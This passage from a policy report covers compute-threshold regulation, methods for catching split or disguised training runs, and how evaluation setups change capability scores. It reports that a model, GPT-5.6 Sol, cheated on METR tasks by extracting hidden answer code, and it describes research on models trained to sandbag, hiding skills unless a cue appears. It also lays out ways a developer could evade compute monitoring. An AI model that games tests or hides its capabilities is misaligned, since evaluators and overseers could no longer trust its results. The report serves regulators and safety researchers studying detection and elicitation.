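A company threshold would cover a large company even if its models were harmless, and it could miss a small company that cheaply distilled a powerful model. Companies might also divide the work with partners, so the law would need a definition of "developer" like the one Casper and colleagues use, which includes separate legal entities in a formal partnership. SB 53's $500 million revenue test is only a partial version of a company threshold, because the law does not cover a rich company whose models all count as less than 10^26 operations.

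### The burden on low-risk models

The main objection to broad counting is that it includes models that pose little danger. For example, a model made by merging two independently trained models counts as having the compute of both, but it is usually not twice as capable. A strict count could also discourage research into methods that use a lot of compute before they prove useful.

The usual reply is that thresholds are so high that only rich companies will ever reach them. Pistillo and colleagues argue that compute thresholds in general spare small companies, universities and individuals, because training a cutting-edge model costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised hardware. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with a model above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 with one above 10^24 FLOP.

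This reply is weaker at the lower thresholds that some of the corrections require. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the proposed EU threshold for distilled models, would cost roughly $700,000. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that reuse is cheap and that many more developers may take it up. One of their examples, the distilled model Orca, was built by a team of six. The number of models is also growing. Erben and colleagues report forecasts of between 25 and about 2,000 models above 10^25 FLOP, for dates up to August 2026. They recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because the current one would cover too many models.

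How much compute to count and where to set the threshold are separate decisions. A regulator worried about burdening developers can count the compute used for the teacher model, the synthetic data and the abandoned runs, and raise the threshold to match. The law might then cover no more models than before, but developers would find it harder to escape by moving work from one category to another. In the EU, a provider can also contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, which gives the developer of a harmless merged model a way to avoid the extra obligations. That procedure takes time and requires lawyers, so it helps a large company more than a small one.

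## Detecting split and undeclared training runs

A developer can evade any compute count by splitting the work so that no single record shows the total, or by not reporting a run at all. Splitting the work, called compute structuring, resembles a way of avoiding bank reports. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so somebody who wants to deposit $45,000 without a report can deposit $9,000 on each of five days. Banks therefore look for small deposits that add up.

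*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) applies this idea to developers that rent chips from cloud providers. A developer can train in stages, with each job starting from the partly trained weights of the previous one. It can also run several jobs at once, on different accounts or with different providers, and have them exchange updates. Or it can disguise training as other work, such as a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist think training in stages is the most practical option because it changes the logistics but almost none of the technical work.

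### Adding up a customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist's first algorithm sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". If the customer declares a job as training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, the algorithm compares three quantities with fixed limits: the total number of operations, the operations per second, and the bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between machines). A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as potentially training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 operations per job, so that the pieces of a split run are also detected.

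The second algorithm adds up one customer's flagged jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. The customer is due for inspection if the combined compute reaches the legal threshold or the combined speed reaches a limit, R. Seferis and Fist want R to be so low that nobody could train a frontier model below it in less than three to four years. For a run of 10^26 operations over three years, that gives

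R = 10^26 / (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

In a hypothetical example, a developer splits a training run into five 30-day jobs of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP each and rents compute from three providers. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

| Job | Provider | Compute | Total at that provider | Total for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | A | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
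| 3 | B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | B | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

No provider sees more than half the threshold, but the customer's total reaches the threshold with the fourth job and exceeds it with the fifth. The algorithm also counts jobs the customer has submitted but not started, so it can raise the alarm before the fourth job runs.

The speed limit would catch this customer at the first job, which performs about 9.6 × 10^18 operations per second, nine times R. The running total matters mostly for customers who work slowly. Five jobs just below the speed limit would take 3.7 years.

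Such a low speed limit would also flag many customers who are far below the threshold. Anyone renting about 1,100 H100 chips reaches R if the provider uses the chips' peak speed, but after a month that customer's total would still be less than 3% of 10^26. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because only a few companies can pay for frontier training. However, far more can pay for 1,100 chips. The algorithm also adds up consecutive jobs without checking whether one continues the other. An alarm is therefore only a reason to look more closely, since the algorithm can't distinguish a laboratory that trains five unrelated models from one that splits a single run.

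### What the argument depends on

Seferis and Fist didn't run their algorithms on real or simulated cloud records. Their analysis rests on five assumptions, and they note that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training.

| Assumption | Reason they give | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training | Hardware, maintenance and energy are very expensive | Developers may own their chips |
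| Providers can record the key figures for each job without reading the customer's code or data | They already collect most of the figures | Proof of what the code did would need new hardware |
| Providers can identify their customers | They already hold names, billing addresses and payment details | One developer can act through several companies |
| Providers may report large jobs to each other or to a central body | With so few providers, sharing is technically easy | Sharing is only partly in place and needs agreement between countries |
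| Developers want a frontier model within about 18 months | Training typically takes about 100 days | A patient developer may accept a longer run |

The third and fourth assumptions matter most in the example. If one company orders the first three jobs and a sister company orders the other two, their totals are 7.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, and neither reaches the threshold. A provider therefore has to know who owns its customers as well as their names.

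Given the fifth assumption, Seferis and Fist call a delay of three years or more "effectively safe", because the state of the art will have moved on and governments will have had time to react. That makes sense if the worry is a secret lead over other developers, but it's less reassuring for a particular dangerous ability, which doesn't become harmless just because other models have overtaken it.

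They argue that disguising a training run can only add activity. A developer can generate fake internet traffic to make training look like a chatbot serving customers, but the training still needs the same operations, speed and bandwidth, so the job still exceeds the limits. This argument is convincing for total operations, provided that the cloud provider measures them. For speed, it depends on the developer being in a hurry. It is weakest for bandwidth, because some training methods need much less communication than others. The argument also covers only training that the algorithm might miss, and not other workloads that it might flag. A real weather simulation can exceed the same limits, and somebody then has to identify it.

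Seferis and Fist acknowledge one failure case, in which several jobs train almost independently and exchange hardly any data until the developer combines the results. The second algorithm would then have no basis for adding the jobs together, and small jobs would be even harder to detect. They doubt that this would work at the frontier. The experiments they knew of reduced communication about 500-fold, but used models with at most a billion parameters and only 32 chips.

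They also argue that a reduction of that size would leave plenty of traffic to detect. For a model with 405 billion parameters of two bytes each, one full exchange takes 810 gigabytes, and 100,000 updates take 81 million. If the provider sets its alarm threshold at a thousandth of that total, or 81,000 gigabytes, a developer that cuts its traffic 500-fold still exchanges 162,000 gigabytes, twice the threshold. The exchanges would also come at regular intervals, from jobs that normally don't need to send data anywhere.

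### Telling disguised training from other work

A provider that wants fewer false alarms has to look at finer patterns than the three totals, and those patterns are easier to disguise. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes the kind of classifier that Seferis and Fist assume. It uses telemetry, which is a chip's readings of its own power use, activity and memory. The researchers tested it on 93 training jobs, 59 of which they had disguised as something else, along with 40 jobs that ran finished models and 19 that were unrelated to AI. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report that telemetry of this kind identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs.

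Telemetry also passes through software that the chips' operator controls. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes how an operator could invent readings or replay those from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. The alternative is a sensor that belongs to the inspector. In that study, researchers attached a current probe to a single chip's power supply and recorded 1,610 traces, 680 of them from attempts to disguise the workload. Kimpson and colleagues cite a probe of this type that distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy and withstood many, but not all, such attempts.

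*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a similar probe to check whether a chip is doing the work its operator has declared. The inspector compares the chip's supply current with recordings of permitted jobs on the same hardware. The paper considers an operator who secretly trains a model while the inspector makes these recordings, but it does not test one who keeps adjusting how the training is disguised until the detector misses it.

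Kimpson and colleagues studied a single power meter for a whole facility, since a probe on every chip would require a lot of equipment. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips calculate and then exchange updates in a cycle that lasts about a second, and power use rises and falls with that cycle. A model serving customers has no steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. The training rhythm drifts when chips overheat or one of them slows down, so the researchers designed a detector that tracks these changes.

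In simulations, a detector using a meter that took at least two readings a second caught at least 96% of unhidden training. The false-alarm rate was 1% per five-minute observation, or about three false alarms a day, so an inspector would have to combine many observations before acting. Only one of eight hiding methods defeated the detector, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of runs.

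Hiding in this way also increased the compute a developer needed to reach the same result, by 93% to 267% in small-scale training. At those rates, a run that normally takes 10^26 operations would take 1.9 to 3.7 × 10^26.

These power data come from a simulated data centre. Its main job drew 90% of the peak power available to AI work, and a smaller run would presumably leave a fainter rhythm. Other machines with a similar cycle can also trigger the detector.

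### Training on privately owned chips

Training runs on rented chips are easier for a regulator to detect because the provider keeps its own records. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) considers a developer that owns its chips and hides them. Its simulation suggests that a well-funded developer could pass the existing compute thresholds by spreading training over many small sites.

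The quality of the resulting models is much less certain. The largest published run with such methods used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of California's threshold. Rahman took his efficiency formulas from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters and extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger. He considers the general finding robust but the exact values above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. His conversion from extra training error to wasted compute also comes from smaller models, and he says it could be wrong in either direction.

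Three other assumptions favour the developer. It has enough good training text never to repeat any, all its machines finish each round of work together, and it is willing to train for up to two years. The time limit comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, as natural logarithms. When these rates are high, a developer does better to start later with better chips and methods. Rahman uses recent growth rates of 1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold a year, which give a T of about four and a half months. He gets 740 days by assuming an international treaty that slows yearly growth to 6%, 50% and 3%. He adds that six months would still be enough to pass the thresholds.

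Rahman rates the possible countermeasures by his own judgement, separately for private organisations and for states. In his ratings, "burden" means the cost to everybody else.

| Countermeasure | Against private organisations | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
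| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A registry works well because scattered training needs more chips than training in one place. It also needs more people to buy, install and repair the chips, and any of those people might report it. Purchases on this scale also leave financial records, which Rahman thinks investigators could use much as they use bank records to investigate structured deposits.

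Existing and proposed registration rules define a large computing cluster by its speed alone. The memory rule addresses this gap by limiting unregistered memory, since memory limits the size of the model a site can hold. Rahman estimates that the rule would force a hidden developer to run about five times as many sites to reach the same model quality, and would raise the cost of an undeclared 10^25 FLOP model by roughly half.

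The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Seferis and Fist assume a cloud provider that can measure every job, while Rahman's scenario has no such provider. The main threat in his paper, scattered training with little communication, is close to the failure case that Seferis and Fist describe. Their optimism about traffic also fits a data centre, where the provider knows which machine sent what, while Rahman has in mind an internet company that sees only encrypted traffic from ordinary-looking connections. The papers do disagree about whether this kind of training will work at frontier scale. Published experiments have grown larger since Seferis and Fist called this unclear, but nobody has shown that it works at 10^26 FLOP.

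Rahman thinks the extra cost makes scattered training unattractive for now. Splitting rented jobs is cheaper, so a regulator that can afford only one system should probably start with cloud records. But if those records work, developers who want to avoid detection will have more reason to move to private chips.

### Checking a reported total

Neither paper deals with a developer that reports its run but understates the total. Erben and colleagues would check such reports by comparing estimates made in different ways. Under their proposal, a developer would report totals from both the hardware method and the parameter method, and the regulator could work out a third from energy use:

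C = (energy used / power per chip) × peak speed × utilisation

For example, assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a run that used 37 gigawatt-hours took about 26 million chip-hours. With H100 chips at 40% utilisation, that is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate doesn't depend on the developer's stated chip count, but it still depends on the utilisation.

Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold difference between estimates as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. The margin is wide because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. In the table, a developer reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and the regulator's estimate is exactly right. The last column shows a stricter limit for comparison.

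| True compute (FLOP) | Difference from the report | Implausible at a factor of ten? | Implausible at a factor of three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10^25 | 2 times | No | No |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 times | No | Yes |
| 9 × 10^25 | 9.5 times | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 12.6 times | Yes | Yes |

The model in the second row is the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so a developer could train a model like that, report a quarter of the compute and pass the tenfold test. In general, the test would miss models up to almost ten times over the threshold. A threefold limit would flag more false reports, but also some honest ones, since the regulator's estimate has errors too. Exceeding that limit would be better treated as a reason to ask for the calculations than as proof of wrongdoing.

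Besides the tenfold test, Erben and colleagues propose treating a mismatch with other disclosed facts as evidence and letting the regulator demand a detailed justification. But they acknowledge that comparing figures that all come from the developer can't detect fraud if the developer falsifies them consistently.

A regulator could also test the finished model as a cross-check. Scaling laws predict performance from compute, so the regulator could work backwards from the model's scores to estimate its training compute. The estimate would be rough because methods keep improving. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, so a high score may only mean that the developer used a newer method.

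### Cloud records, customers and witnesses

Cloud providers can supply figures that don't come from the developer, because they know which chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the machines were connected. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several months probably trained a large model. Erben and colleagues point out that applying the hardware method to these records gives only an upper limit on training compute, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. More detailed records of activity inside and between machines would make the estimate more precise.

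These records are less valuable when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. The EU also faces a legal problem, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues mention a voluntary version, in which developers ask their providers for records to prove they have complied. That would help honest developers but do little about undeclared runs.

To find split or undeclared training runs, a regulator has to know who has enough computing power to train a large model. Know-your-customer rules, like those banks follow to prevent money laundering, would require cloud providers to find out who owns a large customer and what it wants the chips for. A regulator could also keep a map of large clusters, using company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy data.

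President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster just under that limit, running at 40% utilisation, would exceed the EU threshold in about three days and California's in a month. A map built on this limit would therefore leave out many clusters that could train a regulated model.

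A new American export rule already adds up computing power across sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know a data centre will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of combined chip speed. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share resources or workloads. It also covers subsidiaries, and customers that train models on a restricted company's behalf.

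Twelve million units is about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Their combined peak speed is roughly 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, close to the speed limit that Seferis and Fist's three-to-four-year rule implies. At 40% utilisation, these chips would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

The rule also makes it harder to avoid questions about ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre can't or won't say enough about its customers, the supplier must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead. Anyone already providing restricted companies with more computing power than the limit allows has 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes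 License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

But the rule restricts who can use the chips and doesn't measure training runs, so it would not reveal that an American developer had split a run of 10^26 operations. Unlinked data centres also appear to have separate limits, whereas Seferis and Fist would add up a customer's consecutive jobs across all providers.

Whistleblowers can reveal what no provider has on record, such as a false declaration or an unregistered site. The AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower protections, though Erben and colleagues say regulators may need to decide whether these are enough for compute reporting. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would let people who report illegal chip exports receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. The bill still needed House approval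 at that point. It doesn't cover undeclared training, but Rahman wants a similar programme that does.

### Tracking the chips

A chip's location can be checked by measuring how quickly it replies to a signal. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that such checks, combined with physical inspections, are feasible at a "non-trivial cost". They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but the study warns that they have significant shortcomings which have received too little attention.

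In early December 2026, Congress was close to having the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the Chip Security Act, which contains this requirement, in the annual defence bill, but the bill had yet to pass. Nvidia has also said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its software for tracking chips.

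Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that on-site audits are only one of several methods permitted in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill calls these audits "periodic", and an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The bill's final text may differ.

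For compute thresholds, the bill's larger limitation is that it concerns exported chips, so it would not affect a developer that hides a training run inside the United States. Even a complete registry shows only where chips are. An inspector who finds 5,000 of them in a declared data centre still has to establish whether they were used to serve customers or train a model.

### Logs that travel with the data

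A log kept by the hardware itself could be used to answer that question. In *Part II* of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose attaching a small, auditable processor to each AI chip and enclosing both so that tampering leaves evidence. In their strongest design, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which keeps a running count of the chip's operations.

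Whenever a chip sends data to another, it also sends its log. The receiving chip adds any sources missing from its own log, and for the others it keeps the higher of the two counts. Keeping a separate count for each source prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each log held only a combined total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. The log for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

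This would defeat the split in the invented example. The partly trained weights would carry a log of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP after the first job and 1.25 × 10^26 after the fifth, regardless of who ordered each job, as long as all the providers used the new hardware. If a chip used a teacher model's output, the log would also include the teacher's operations. It could miss work whose results never left the chip that produced them, such as generating drafts of training text that were then rejected. Some of the counting rules in the previous section include that work.

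A developer might try to remove the log by saving the weights elsewhere and bringing them back as if they were new data. Petrie and Aarne therefore have the system record the amount of outside data and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later inspect the data, confirm, for instance, that people wrote it, and sign the same hash. The log then shows which data an auditor has checked.

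If nobody audits the data, the system can delay it. Suppose the hardware stops every job at 10^26 operations and delays outside data by three months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 in stages would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. For jobs that run at the same time, a delay of a few seconds might be enough, since the chips have to exchange updates constantly. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without delay, but the system would track their total to keep it small.

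In a simpler form of logging, the hardware could store fingerprints of the chip's memory at random moments. The developer would later have to produce matching copies of the memory, along with the code and data that explain how each copy led to the next. Such an audit is intrusive and takes skilled engineers a lot of time. To protect trade secrets, the records could stay with the developer unless there is an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder.

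None of this is ready for general use. In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology for a full system of on-chip logs wasn't available. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes current chips as providing little telemetry that an outsider can trust and explores timing and memory measurements as a partial substitute.

Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that deployment could take two to four years if the parts are easy to add to existing chips or if new firmware (the chips' built-in control software) is enough. Building the system into new chips would be more secure but slower. They estimate that this would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chipmaker starts, with one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier work. Until then, a developer could combine new, tracked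 chips with older ones that keep no log. Rahman notes that recent training methods can use different kinds of chip in the same run.

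## How the test setup changes the result of a release evaluation

Even an accurate record of training compute only helps a regulator choose which models to examine more closely. That examination usually includes a test of what the model can do, and the score depends on the test setup, or harness, as well as the model. A developer that wants its model to look less capable can change the instructions, memory, time limit or scoring without changing the weights. An evaluator short of time or money can get the same low score by accident.

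### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. In September 2026 the benchmark's organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Semi-Private set. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

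The harnesses differ mainly in what information stays available to the model. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, when the conversation gets long, replaces older material with a summary (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
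|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

Memory affected the score far more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring runs also cost less.

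OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely reason, based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra suggest the same thing.

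ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Comparing scores across the two setups is misleading. TNW reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

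For a release decision, the Provider Adapter figure is the more relevant of the two, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its own products. Even that figure may understate what a user could get from a model. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help. That is a good reason to exclude the results from a comparison with people, but a release test should include the tools because someone misusing the model would have them too.

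Outsiders can also build strong harnesses. Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source harness, says that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. If the vendor's claim holds up, a release test in the Standard harness would have missed most of what customers could do with the model on this kind of task.

### One set of runs, three results

The scoring rule can change a result even when the runs stay the same. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time (METR, 2026). Task length is measured by the time a person would need, not the model's running time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

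| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

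Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures shows how often it did the task as set, but the model might also have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with software work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval stretches from 13 hours to more than a year. If a release rule set its limit at 40 hours (an invented figure), Sol would pass under the usual method, which counts these attempts as failures, and fail under the other two.

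METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research, so the test meant to inform this judgement contributed little to it. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the harness can affect how much the choice of scoring rule matters.

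### How much effort to put into elicitation

Elicitation usually begins with better prompts and moves on to tools, repeated attempts, larger budgets and fine-tuning. How far an evaluator should go depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's commitment to match its elicitation effort to the resources of the people in each threat scenario. The developer received 75% on this point, with a request for more detail about those resources.

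Improving the prompt takes almost no resources, but the effect is hard to predict. Tools can improve performance much more, but the compute-equivalent gain from a tool varies so widely between tests that no standard correction would work.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effects of repeated attempts and larger budgets. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The team ran six models on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the team told the model whether each answer was right or how many points it had earned, and in the rest, only that its answer had been saved.

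The budget is the total number of tokens the model may use in a run. The table gives average gains in percentage points, except HealthBench's budget gain, which is in that benchmark's own points.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 | 25.2 | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 |
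| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 12.7 | 16.0 | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains from resubmitting and from a larger budget overlap, so they can't be added together. Compute matters on the two software benchmarks, but raising the budget further adds little because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%.

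A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later gave a different one. This assumes that somebody can pick out the right answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The right scoring rule for a release test depends on the risk. Someone attacking a computer system can often see at once whether an attempt worked, so the any-answer score is realistic. Someone who can't tell good instructions from bad ones benefits less from extra attempts.

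The token budget strongly affects the results of cybersecurity tests. AISI estimated the length of the hacking exercises that the most advanced models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. This length was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. A low budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones a release test most needs to cover.

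Larger token budgets can be inexpensive. AISI put the average cost of a run with the 50-million-token limit at around $10, and the maximum below $60. Success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each further doubling adds about the same number of percentage points, and there is no obvious point at which an evaluator should stop raising the budget.

McFadyen and colleagues offer a way to check whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out:

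growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)

The growth rate is the number of percentage points a model's score rises per tenfold increase in token budget. Suppose a model scores 57% with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million. Its growth rate is 3 / log10(2), or about 10 points, so the 60% is a lower bound on what the model can do. The researchers treat growth below 1 point as weak. On AISI's short hacking exercises, all ten models were above 1 point at the 50-million-token limit.

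Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. The trend in AISI's hacking results over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A release test that keeps the same modest token budget every year will therefore tend to underestimate the newest models the most.

### Models trained to hide a skill

More tokens and attempts improve the results of a model that is performing as well as it can. But a developer could train a model to perform badly unless a particular cue appears in the input. Evaluators who don't know the cue would then underestimate what the model can do for people who know it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and they train models this way to find out which elicitation methods work. Because they know the cue, they can check how much the model was underperforming.

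In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to test whether auditors could find models that hide skills. One team prepared five models, two of which hid skills, and trained some of them to behave oddly in harmless ways. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the two, using prompts, transcripts and probes on the models' activations. It classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and cleared one that was hiding skills on many tests.

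The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training the model it had cleared on a single correct answer to a test question restored that model's full performance. Analysis after the contest showed that the same method would have worked on the other hidden-skill model, which underperformed only in hacking exercises with tools. That model's cue was a small formatting detail, so two evaluators with slightly different software could have got different scores from the same weights.

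Fine-tuning was better at bringing out skills than at showing that a model had hidden them. It raised the science test score of one model that wasn't hiding skills by 10 points. In the hacking exercises, it raised the second hidden-skill model's score by about 35 points, compared with 13 points from the cue alone. Whether the skills were hidden matters less for a release decision, because someone who can fine-tune the model for misuse gets the higher performance either way.

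The choice of training examples also mattered. Training on a different task did not reliably expose the model that hid a single skill, and training the models not to refuse had no effect on either model. Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models, including those from a practice round, and warn that models with such a simple cue may be easier to unlock than others.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning was much less effective on some models. The paper compares methods on models prompted to underperform and models trained to do so. Some of the trained models also had circuit-breaking, which diverts internal activations and makes the skill harder to recover. The table shows accuracy in percent.

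| Method | Prompted: Mistral-24B (24.3 before) | Prompted: Qwen3-32B (27.3 before) | Prompted: Llama-3.3-70B (16.5 before) | Trained with a cue: Mistral base / instruct | Circuit-broken: Mistral base / instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the answer for the model | 30.8 | 67.8 | 27.8 | 57.0 / 50.3 | 60.8 / 25.4 |
| Give five worked examples | 15.6 | 73.0 | 20.0 | 57.8 / 51.4 | 26.8 / 28.1 |
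| Add random noise to the weights | 33.0 | 56.5 | 40.7 | 15.6 / 15.5 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| Fine-tune a small set of added weights | 64.9 | 57.1 | 74.5 | 39.2 / 21.5 | 55.2 / 34.0 |
| Fine-tune all weights | 68.1 | 63.6 | – | 28.2 / 17.8 | 58.4 / 29.4 |
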